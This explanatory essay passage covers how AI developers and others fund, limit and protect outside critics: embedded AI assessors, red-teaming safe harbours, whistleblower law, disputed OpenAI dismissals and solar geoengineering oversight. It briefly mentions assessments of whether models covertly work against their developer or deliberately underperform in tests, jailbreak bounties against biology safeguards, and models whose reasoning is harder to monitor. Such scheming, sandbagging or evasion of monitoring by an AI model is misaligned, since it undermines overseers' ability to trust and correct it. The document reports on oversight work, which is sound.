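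METR planned to fund this work itself. Clubic reports that METR's other researchers, even those working with Anthropic on something else, cannot see what the embedded team is doing, a restriction meant to protect Anthropic's secrets. This is sensible, but it prevents the team from asking its most experienced colleagues to check its reasoning.

Anthropic has three levels of access for evaluators. Those at the lowest level investigate a narrow subject and need the company's approval to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is at the highest level, with similar publication rights and access like an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level and is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic may move it to a higher level after the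 review. Giving a new partner less access at first is reasonable, but an assessor that hopes to move up has a reason to be agreeable in its first report.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, thought the comparison counted against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he said that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

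The comparison with bank examiners is also weak because examiners work for a regulator, and the bank can't choose or dismiss them. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency raises most of its money from fees on the banks it supervises, so banks pay for their examiners without hiring them. No AI developer has an equivalent arrangement with METR or Accenture.

### OpenAI's November agreements

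OpenAI announced its four assessors two months after Altman's promise. According to ITPro, they could use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, such as source code, training data and saved versions of unfinished models, but only as far as each assessment required. The table compares the terms of these agreements with Anthropic's.

| Assessor | Task | Limits on access | Publication | Who pays |
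|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute | METR, from donations |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Model behaviour and safeguards | Still under discussion in October | Anthropic reserves approval for new evaluators | Anthropic |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Narrow | Needs approval | Unclear |
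| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type | That run only, at first | After redactions | METR, which takes no fee for risk assessments |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against the company | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it can interview | Two reports, after redactions | Unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own safety tests | Six weeks; selected models and staff | No public results on models used only internally | Unclear |
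| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and fixing models during training | "Deep access", not defined | Some findings; mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Unclear |

Apollo has the clearest publication terms of the four, which thezvi quotes. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not request cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. If it learns something from an employee, it must either establish the fact independently or ask OpenAI to confirm it formally. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. Readers would then know that something was missing, but an employee's undocumented warning might never reach them.

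As thezvi points out, Goodfire's role is closest to ordinary contract work because its main audience is the company it is assessing. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. If so, Goodfire has shown that it values its independence. But it is awkward for Goodfire to assess a company that might buy it, and its help with fixing models is better described as a safety service than as a check on OpenAI.

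Researchers' main complaint was that none of this gave assessors access like an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessments were very narrow in scope and that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. She thought interviews were important because employees can point out what an assessor has overlooked. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. None of the assessors could read the company's Slack messages, in which staff discuss their work.

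Tomek Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach before the company dismissed him in October. He has a personal dispute with the company, but the published terms support his description of the access. Thezvi adds that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he considers the main purpose of embedding assessors.

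OpenAI's head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, replied that the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for the safety claims under review. OpenAI also said that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. OpenAI has a point about depth, because a team of six with four months and the right training records may learn more about deception than a team that can attend every meeting. METR can also choose its own priorities within the training run it is studying. But assessors with narrow assignments can only answer questions that OpenAI has already agreed to ask.

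The lack of industry standards, which OpenAI also mentioned, is a weaker excuse, because there were none in October either, when Anthropic gave METR access to most of its internal systems. OpenAI plans a second Transluce assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027 and has a preliminary agreement with METR for a broader study of its monitoring. If the new agreements let assessors read staff messages and choose whom to interview, the November terms will look like a cautious start. But OpenAI can also end the arrangement without dismissing anyone if it lets these short agreements expire.

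### What auditors can expect from the law and the White House accord

Governments have so far focused more on who is qualified to assess AI companies than on who hires and pays the assessors. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one bill that set up a framework for licensed assessors called Independent Verification Organizations and another that created a state registry of AI auditors. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would also create Independent Verification Organizations. CNBC reports that Anthropic and OpenAI supported the California bills. Connecticut and Virginia have taken steps towards similar systems.

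Freedman, who urged Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act, runs Fathom, the policy nonprofit that introduced the idea of these organisations in 2025 and helped draft the Act. He argues that without government oversight, assessors could come to depend on large AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing would help if a government took licences away from assessors who did poor work. But Fathom's model is a marketplace, and if developers can choose among licensed assessors, the assessors still have to compete for business and a lenient one may get more of it. To prevent this, a law could have the regulator assign a licensed assessor and bill the developer, much as Ontario's panels ordered companies to pay intervenors the companies had not chosen.

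The White House accord of September 29 is weaker because it is voluntary. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" but does not specify how the reviews should work. CNBC found that it was unresolved who would fund the assessors, what access they would have and whom they would report to. The word "partner" suggests that each company picks its own auditor. Anthropic could apparently satisfy the accord with either Accenture, which it pays, or METR, which it does not pay.

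## Protecting critics from retaliation and exclusion

Critics can achieve little if the developer can keep them away from the product, stop them from publishing or punish them afterwards. A grant from any source removes none of these obstacles and gives critics more to lose. Agricultural scientists who studied genetically modified crops faced this problem even though many had secure jobs and well-equipped laboratories.

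### Seed that scientists could buy but not study

Much of the corn grown in the United States makes its own insecticide, using genes from a soil bacterium. Insects can evolve resistance to the insecticide, so the EPA sets conditions on how companies sell the seed. The agency needs evidence from real fields to know whether the conditions work, and entomologists at public universities are well placed to collect it.

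Anyone who bought the seed had to accept the company's user agreement. Companies used these agreements to stop farmers replanting patented seed, but the agreements also prohibited research. A scientist who bought a bag from a dealer still needed the company's permission to test how well the corn killed rootworms.

In February 2009, 26 corn-insect scientists complained to the EPA that "no truly independent research can be legally conducted on many critical questions" about the crops. Andrew Pollack reported in The New York Times that the scientists withheld their names because they feared the companies would cut them off from research, though several agreed to speak to him openly. Anyone could still check the complaint by reading the agreements.

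The companies did approve many studies. This made the restriction harder to notice than a ban and let them favour convenient studies, as companies do in Holman and Bruner's model. Permission to do a study also didn't guarantee permission to publish it. *Under wraps*, Emily Waltz's 2009 article in Nature Biotechnology, describes researchers who tested an experimental corn at the request of the seed company Pioneer. Almost all the ladybirds that ate it died, and Pioneer forbade the researchers to publish. Other scientists therefore couldn't check the result, which may have been wrong.

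The industry conceded part of this within months. In September 2009 the American Seed Trade Association published principles under which a company could sign one general agreement with a university. Scientists there could then study seed already on sale, including its yield and its effects on pests and the environment, and publish the results without asking permission for each project.

Scientists still needed separate permission to study seed that was not yet on sale, although a bad result could most easily change a regulator's decision at that stage. The companies had some reason for this, because unreleased seed contains trade secrets and planting unapproved crops is restricted. They also kept their restrictions on breeding from the seed and reverse engineering it. The principles were voluntary, so they did not help scientists whose universities had no agreement with a company.

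Two years later, Aaron Gassmann and colleagues at Iowa State University reported that rootworms in some Iowa fields had evolved resistance to a type of Monsanto corn. The new principles may have played no part in that study. But farmers needed to know about the resistance, and a company selling the corn had little commercial reason to publicise it.

### Testing an AI model without losing the account

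A company that has released an AI model can close outsiders' accounts, though it cannot stop them from trying the model in the first place. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison has to ask it, and an automatic monitor can't easily distinguish that person from someone who intends to use the poison.

In late 2023, the film artist Reid Southen found that the image generator Midjourney would reproduce frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned him, then banned him again after he opened another account. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus still published the results, but the bans would have ended a study that needed months of access.

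*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes that AI companies make two promises to people who test their models in good faith and follow their rules for reporting faults. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue them. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to suspend their accounts. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal. To stop criminals from posing as researchers, a university or another trusted body could vet applicants. Alternatively, the company could explain each suspension and allow an independent appeal.

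A developer's promise not to sue researchers would achieve little without a promise not to close their accounts, because a lawsuit is expensive and public, while closing an account costs almost nothing. In 2024 researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the law against bypassing digital locks, so that they could study bias and other faults in AI models. The office recommended against it, largely because it thought the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their own platforms rather than from that law.

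By 2025 the companies were offering some outsiders much more access than an ordinary account provides. OpenAI has described letting testers in cybersecurity and biosafety use its models with and without their safeguards. It also let several organisations read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer, to check whether the model was deliberately underperforming in a test. But OpenAI chose these testers, so critics it had not invited did not get this access.

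OpenAI also pays some outsiders to find faults. In 2025 it offered $25,000 to the first person who could defeat all the biology safeguards of its ChatGPT agent with a single method. Participants had to apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement that covered their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. It is sensible to keep a working method of getting dangerous answers secret, but keeping every finding secret prevents the public from learning that the safeguards failed.

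In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such reward programmes for many companies, published a standard promise that its clients can adopt. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and to exempt it from some of their terms of service. This is close to what Longpre and colleagues wanted, but it binds only the companies that adopt it, and only for their own systems.

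A developer can also put pressure on critics who don't use its models. Fortune (2025) reported that Encode, a policy nonprofit with three employees, accused OpenAI of using a subpoena, a legal demand for documents, to intimidate it while it was working on California's AI safety law. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, another watchdog group, also received a subpoena, which he said amounted to a demand for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI, which was in a legal fight with Elon Musk, said it wanted to know whether he was backing its critics. That is a fair question in a lawsuit, but a list of a group's confidential contacts goes well beyond what is needed to answer it, and the people on the list might not talk to the group again.

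### Employees before 2026

Employees already have the access that outsiders lack. Because the developer pays their salaries, they are in a sense the critics it funds most generously, but they are also the ones it can most easily punish.

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement not to disparage the company. Those who refused, or who criticised it later, could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned) (SiliconANGLE, 2024). For many, this equity was worth far more than a year's salary. A few days after the clause became public, OpenAI said it would not enforce it.

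In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat reproduced. They pointed out that whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the dangers they worried about involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, support open criticism, create an anonymous way for employees to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and protect employees who went public after other methods had failed. They accepted that employees should avoid revealing trade secrets unnecessarily. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) presented the letter as a request to speak without fear, both inside the company and in public.

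A month later, anonymous whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and five senators had written to the company about safety, according to Whistleblower Network News. In their letter, published by Senator Brian Schatz's office, the senators noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict rules against retaliation and a channel for whistleblowers. They asked whether OpenAI followed the same practices.

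### What whistleblower law now covers

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has protected some employees of frontier AI developers since January 1, 2026. A developer may not punish them for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The largest developers must also give these employees a way to report concerns anonymously within the company.

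The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which excludes outside assessors and campaigners. It also applies only to reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, or colleagues with the power to investigate or fix the problem, so it does not cover reports to an outside safety organisation.

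The European Union's protection is broader in some respects. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. The directive covers contractors as well as employees, and it can protect people who go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But it protects only those who report breaches of EU law, so the gap criticized in the 2024 letter has not entirely closed.

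### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its technical contact for the outside review of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation. All three had urged OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable so that people could monitor it.

The dismissals followed a September 1 article in The Information, which claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, a private messaging app.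 The messages were to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, who had helped METR with the Hugging Face review. A week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

OpenAI says the researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says it found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to contact with METR. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

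Two of the researchers say OpenAI itself linked their firing to their contact with outside assessors. Korbak says the company told him, orally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says it told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) adds that he took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. He had sent Greenblatt a proposal on keeping models' reasoning visible, but says he was authorised to discuss it and first removed anything secret. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he publicly said he thought OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

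Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. The company had given her access to the account for recruiting and, she says, failed to remove it when she asked. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to the company's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself. The three also deny in the letter that any of them was the source for The Information, and Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the publication.

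Several facts support OpenAI's account. An employer investigating a leak can reasonably worry about messages that delete themselves, even if, as Korbak says, many people in Silicon Valley use that setting as a routine precaution. 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition asking the government to slow AI development, apparently without losing their jobs over it. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad that he was allowed to say so. If OpenAI were dismissing people simply for speaking out, it could have dismissed many others.

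But these facts also fit the researchers' account, because Korbak and Balesni, unlike most of the signatories, worked closely with outsiders. OpenAI has not said publicly what information they mishandled, and the three say it never told them in writing. Korbak and colleagues add that the company was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face review during the review. Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, sympathises with them but accepts that OpenAI may have good reasons that it cannot legally or ethically share.

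Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI led to similar disputes. In April 2024 the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had also dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO. A company with thousands of employees will dismiss some critics for good reasons, so the three disputes don't prove retaliation. They do show how little outsiders can learn when only the employer has seen the evidence.

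Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI on October 29 what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissing them. They requested answers by November 13 and a promise that the company would not dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. Their letter also cited a report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, the executives replied that testing had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. By early December, no court, regulator or outside investigator had publicly determined which account of the dismissals was right.

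Under Senate Bill 53, Korbak's warnings to superiors that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models might count as protected reports, if he had reason to think that the danger was catastrophic and specific. His messages to METR and Greenblatt probably would not, because the law does not list outside assessors among the people an employee may tell. A company could therefore lawfully dismiss an employee for talking to outside assessors. If the employee had also warned superiors, a court would have to work out which had led to the dismissal.

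The researchers feared OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI continued the work, but on new terms that were narrower than Altman had promised. Korbak also says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. He is an interested party reporting private conversations, but the effect is plausible even if OpenAI behaved properly. Employees who don't know what got their colleagues dismissed have good reason to avoid anything similar, including conduct the company would have allowed.

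### What a developer can fairly withhold

Some secrecy is justified. OpenAI faces a real threat of espionage, and the Free Press Journal mentions the arrest of a man accused of bugging the company's meeting rooms. Details of a model's design could be worth billions to a rival, and an assessor seldom needs all of them to judge whether the model behaves dangerously. Anthropic tells its employees to share information with METR except in listed categories, such as model architectures, so they can talk freely about everything else. An OpenAI employee without approval cannot speak to Apollo in confidence, because Apollo must tell the company first.

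The researchers at OpenAI were worried that a new design would make a model's reasoning harder to read. The exception for architecture, however, prevents assessors from warning about this in advance, because they are not allowed to learn anything about the design. A reasonable compromise would be to let one or two vetted people examine the design and report only whether it makes monitoring harder.

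Security concerns usually justify delaying a critic's findings but not suppressing them permanently. People who find flaws in ordinary software often give the maker about 90 days to fix them before publishing. A method for getting weapons advice from an AI model may need to stay secret for longer, but the critic can still report that the safeguards failed, how serious the failure was and whether the company has fixed it.

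Users' conversations with a chatbot can include medical and legal problems, so critics should not be able to copy them, and the company has good reason to control where critics work. But privacy is a poor reason to refuse them all evidence about how people use the product. Researchers can work on the company's own computers, with names removed, just as Krewski's team checked Harvard's health records without making them public.

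A developer may also want to keep particular people off an assessor's team. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member. It would be reasonable to reject someone who was about to join a rival. But if the company can reject people without giving a reason, it can also exclude past critics, and other assessors will notice.

### Minimum terms for a funded critic

A company or fund could write the following terms into any grant or contract for outside criticism. Each term responds to a problem in the cases above.

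1. The critic may test anything that an ordinary customer can buy, without asking permission for each study. If the grant is for work before release, it must specify what access the critic will get and when.
2. The developer will not sue the critic or close an account because of good-faith tests that follow published safety rules. If it suspects misuse it can suspend access at once, but it must give written reasons and allow a quick appeal to someone it does not employ.
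3. As with other funded research, the critic may publish after a fixed period and a neutral person settles disputes. The developer can ask for cuts only to protect trade secrets, security or personal data.
4. The critic may always describe the limits on the work, including refused access and the effect of any cuts. In December 2026 Apollo's head of research complained publicly that OpenAI was offering access to only part of one model's training. OpenAI's research chief replied that this misrepresented the offer, as Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports. Readers can judge such a dispute only if both sides are free to talk about it.
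5. No agreement may forbid criticism, and criticism cannot cost anyone money or shares that they have already earned. A third party should hold the grant, so that the developer cannot stop a payment after a bad result.
6. The developer gives its employees written rules on what they may tell the critic and how. It may discipline someone who breaks them, but it must identify the rule and the conduct in writing, and the employee can ask an outside reviewer to examine the evidence in confidence.
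7. Nothing in the agreement prevents anyone from reporting a danger to a regulator or another public authority.

These terms would not stop every leak, and a dishonest critic could abuse them until the developer noticed. The developer could still suspend access, ask for cuts and dismiss employees who break clear rules, but it would have to give reasons each time that someone else could check. An outside reviewer might have found that OpenAI was right to dismiss all three researchers, and the remaining staff would then have known what to avoid.

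## Preventing the duty from being used for delay

Written reasons, appeals and outside tests all take time. An opponent who wants to stop a product can ask for more of them than necessary, and a developer who wants to avoid a new law can ask legislators to wait for one more study. Delay here means time added to a decision without a matching gain in knowledge or safety.

The harm from delay depends on what continues in the meantime. If opponents delay a technology, people go without its benefits, whereas developers who delay regulation can keep selling the technology without new rules. Either group can claim that the science isn't ready, and may sincerely believe it.

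### A test for delay

Suppose a safety test takes *t* months and costs *S* to run, and that each month of waiting costs society *B* in lost benefits. There is a probability *p* that the test will reveal a fault in time for someone to fix it, and so prevent a loss of *L*. The test is worth the time if

*pL* > *Bt* + *S*

If a two-month test costs $1 million and each month of waiting costs $10 million, the total cost is $21 million. A 2 per cent chance of preventing a $2 billion loss is worth $40 million, so the test should go ahead. If it finds nothing, a repeat might have only a 0.5 per cent chance of finding something. That chance is worth $10 million, less than the $20 million cost of waiting, so the repeat would be an unjustified delay.

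Delaying a law involves a similar trade-off. Harm continues while legislators wait, but new evidence might stop them from passing a bad rule.

Nobody knows these figures precisely, and each side will favour the ones that suit it. But people who ask for more time can still say what question they want to answer, which answer would change the decision, and when the work will end. If they can't, they are probably seeking delay rather than an answer. Judging them by the result alone would be unfair, because a test that finds nothing may still have been a sensible precaution.

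Consultation meets this definition if the answers could make the work safer or better informed. But many people also value consent for its own sake. Residents may believe they have a right to be consulted about an experiment above their homes, even if the researchers learn nothing from them. Someone who holds this view would allow more time than the definition does.

### How Harvard's balloon experiment ended

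Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. The best-known method would spray fine particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins 4 to 12 miles up. Large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect, and Mount Pinatubo's in 1991 temporarily cooled the planet by a few tenths of a degree. But the particles would not remove carbon dioxide, and they might change rainfall. If spraying stopped suddenly, the temperature would rise quickly.

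In 2014 researchers at Harvard proposed a small outdoor experiment called SCoPEx. A balloon would release a few kilograms of material, mainly calcium carbonate, and instruments would measure how the particles behaved. Talati (2025), in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, says this amount was less than a typical plane flight emits. She sat on an independent committee that Harvard set up in 2019 to advise on the experiment.

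The team planned a flight from a space centre near Kiruna, in northern Sweden, for June 2021. It would only have tested the equipment, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents organisations of the Indigenous Saami people, objected in an open letter with Swedish environmental groups. They complained of a lack of dialogue and pointed out that nobody on the advisory committee came from Sweden, according to Sanborn and Sapinski's *Who Funds and Who Pays*, an April 2026 study for the German Heinrich Böll Foundation, which opposes solar geoengineering.

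The committee recommended suspending the flight until it had consulted the public in Sweden, and the researchers, the Keutsch Group, said they fully supported this. Accounts differ on who called the flight off. *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021) reported that the scientists cancelled it, but Geoengineering Monitor's *The HOME! Alliance celebrates the defeat of a high-profile solar geoengineering experiment* (2024) credits the Swedish Space Corporation.

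The experiment never took place anywhere else. The team told the committee in August 2023 that it had suspended work, and Harvard announced on March 18, 2024 that the project was over (Shaw and Stock, *An Update on SCoPEx*). Frank Keutsch, who led the project, said it was "time to focus on other innovative research avenues", Scientific American reported. Harvey (2024), in *Harvard shuts down geoengineering experiment*, instead blames opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents, and the campaign group ETC Group (2024) claimed a victory. The team certainly lost its Swedish site because of opposition, but it had also considered a site in the United States, so opposition may not be the whole explanation.

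Nearly three years passed between the cancelled flight and the end of the project, and the balloon produced no data on particles. The committee developed a framework that others can use to judge such experiments. Much of this work could have happened before anyone chose a launch site, since Harvard appointed the committee five years after the researchers proposed the experiment. Jinnah, Talati and colleagues (2024), in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?*, conclude that standard rules set in advance could reduce tensions. In its closing statement, the SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024) advised Harvard to set clear criteria and decision points for any future launch. If these had been in place in 2021, both the researchers and the objectors would have known what the flight required and what could stop it.

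Leaving the public out did not save time either. In 2024 a team led by the University of Washington sprayed sea salt from the deck of an old aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study how to brighten clouds. The organisers had checked that this was legal, but Talati reports that local officials and residents did not learn the experiment's full scope until after it had begun. The city council stopped it, although independent studies found no harm to health or the environment.

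### A voice without a veto

In *Plans to cool the Earth by blocking sunlight are gaining momentum* (2024), doctoral students Van Wijngaarden, Hindes and Colomer argue that research projects should include opponents of solar geoengineering. They describe two academic camps with separate meetings and publications. The opponents are mostly social scientists, and the supporters mostly natural scientists and engineers. No effective global rules exist, and they fear that rules written only by supporters would miss important risks. They admit that bringing the camps together would be difficult, because supporters are tempted to avoid people who reject the basis of their work, and some opponents would have to join research they have said should stop.

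Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, thinks some opponents want much more than inclusion. In Legal Planet's *Arguments over Solar Geoengineering Research*, he describes demands for a binding international system before any research starts, and for public consultations with the power to forbid each project. He argues that these demands would cause so much delay, uncertainty and expense that they would amount to a ban. He notes that the Swedish centre had launched 650 balloons since 1978 without similar objections. Apart from the lack of early consultation, the complaints about the Harvard flight concerned the whole planet rather than the area around Kiruna. In his view, the local groups were claiming a veto over research anywhere.

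Parson also describes a double bind. Opponents fear that research will lead politicians to neglect cuts in emissions, or to use the technology recklessly. Finding out how likely this is, and how to prevent it, requires studying both the technology and its politics. But if the research itself is the danger, no finding can justify doing it. A demand for more evidence is then delay by definition, because no evidence would satisfy it. People who want a permanent ban should argue for one openly, and many do.

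Sanborn and Sapinski give opponents a better argument. They say a small experiment cannot show what large-scale use would do, because natural variations in the weather would hide the effect. An experiment big enough to show it would already be a deployment. So researchers would learn little from a small test and then ask for a larger one. If Sanborn and Sapinski are right, the small test would waste time, and opponents have a good reason to object to it.

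Talati replies that small experiments can measure things that computer models handle badly, such as the chemistry of particles in the stratosphere, and can show that a method does not work. This is a good reason to run some of them. But releasing a kilogram of chalk would not show what happens to the monsoon, so researchers should say in advance which question each experiment can answer. The controls that Parson accepts would also reduce the risk of drifting into larger tests. They include limits on the size of experiments and preset break-points at which a programme must be reconsidered and possibly ended.

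A research programme could pay opponents to examine its plans, suggest questions and publish a dissent at each break-point. Someone else would decide whether the programme continues. Some opponents will refuse, fearing that their presence would make the research look respectable. The programme should be able to continue without them, but it should not claim their support.

### Who pays for solar geoengineering

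Sanborn and Sapinski found that known spending on solar geoengineering rose from under $6 million in 2020 to over $60 million in 2025, in 2024 prices. Most of the 2025 money came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency, which provided over $55 million. The table shows how ARIA divided its grants.

| Type of research | Grants | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
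| Small outdoor experiments | 5 | $30.6 million | 54% |
| Outdoor monitoring | 4 | $11.2 million | 20% |
| Laboratory experiments | 1 | $6.1 million | 11% |
| Computer modelling | 7 | $4.9 million | 9% |
| Governance and ethics | 5 | $3.5 million | 6% |
| Total | 22 | $56.3 million | 100% |

The share for governance and ethics is close to the 5 per cent minimum for ethics in US genome research. ARIA's outdoor experiments received nearly nine times as much. The agency appointed an independent oversight committee, which includes Talati, but it has no authority over research that ARIA does not fund.

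The figures for the whole field are incomplete. Most payments had no published value, and Sanborn and Sapinski think the real total is at least three to four times higher. Their search missed the main campaigns against solar geoengineering, so their figures can't show how much money each side has. Their publisher, the Heinrich Böll Foundation, also wants this funding to end and has given money to critical groups. Still, nearly all the payments they found to advocacy and awareness groups came from private sources, so a government that paid only for research would leave the public debate to groups with wealthy supporters.

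### Stardust and its paid adviser

The study's data end in September 2025, a month before Stardust Solutions announced a $60 million investment. Stardust is a US-Israeli company, founded in 2023, that is developing a reflective particle and a system to spread it. Marcus writes in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* that the investment was the largest ever in a company of this kind. It brought the total Stardust had raised to $75 million, more than all of ARIA's grants combined.

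Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, makes a strong case against waiting. He told Marcus that governments might decide in ten years that they need this technology and find that nobody has finished the research. But the company's schedule left little time for others to check its work. *The Strange and Totally Real Plan to Blot Out the Sun* (Mathiesen and Hiar, 2025) reports that a 2023 investor presentation planned a "gradual temperature reduction demonstration" for 2027 and allowed for worldwide use by 2035. The presentation also showed that Stardust had already released test particles from a light aircraft in Israel. Yedvab said the company's thinking had since become more nuanced.

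In 2024 Stardust hired Janos Pasztor, a former United Nations climate official, to advise it on governance. He worried about the company's desire for profit, but thought he might persuade it to be more open. He gave his $27,000 fee to charity. In his published report, he urged Stardust to name its investors and to promise publicly not to deploy its technology until scientists understood the risks and benefits.

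Pasztor said the company accepted almost everything in the draft when he went through it with its staff. A year later, its website linked to his report but did not name the investors or include the promise. Yedvab said that "it is not for companies to tell policymakers" which mechanisms to adopt. This does not address Pasztor's proposal, because a company can limit its own conduct without telling a government what to do. Stardust spent $260,000 on lobbying in Washington in 2025 up to November, nearly ten times Pasztor's fee.

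In April 2026 Stardust released a 14-page paper on safety and a longer set of guiding principles, which it called a voluntary code of conduct (Hiar, 2026, *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*). In the paper, Stardust called for particles that are safe for people and the environment, systems operators can scale up or down, and precise monitoring. In SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans*, Talati objected that nobody outside the company could verify whether it followed the principles, and that the particle was still secret. Pasztor welcomed the new details there, but said that without an account of how Stardust was applying the principles, the exercise was "more PR than real transparency". Yedvab replied that Stardust would publish its science and disclose what the particle contains over the coming months.

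Pasztor was free to criticise the company in public, and did. But Stardust did not have to act on his advice or explain by a fixed date why it would not. A contract could have required a written answer to each recommendation within, say, 60 days. Pasztor would still have had no veto, but the company would have found it harder to accept his advice in general while ignoring specific recommendations.

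*Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment* (Temple, 2024) reports the climate economist Gernot Wagner's warning that responsible researchers who withdraw leave room for irresponsible ones. Stardust already existed, so the cancellation did not create it. But the company tested particles without public notice and had neither a public plan nor an advisory committee, while Harvard's team had both and never flew its experiment. If openness attracts all the objections, other researchers may choose secrecy, and Talati says that some scientists are considering doing so. *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (Heatmap News, 2026) reports that researchers, advocates and funders met behind closed doors in November 2026. A duty to fund research and criticism therefore has to cover everyone who does similar work, not just those who volunteer.

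### Whether safety duties slow AI or protect large companies

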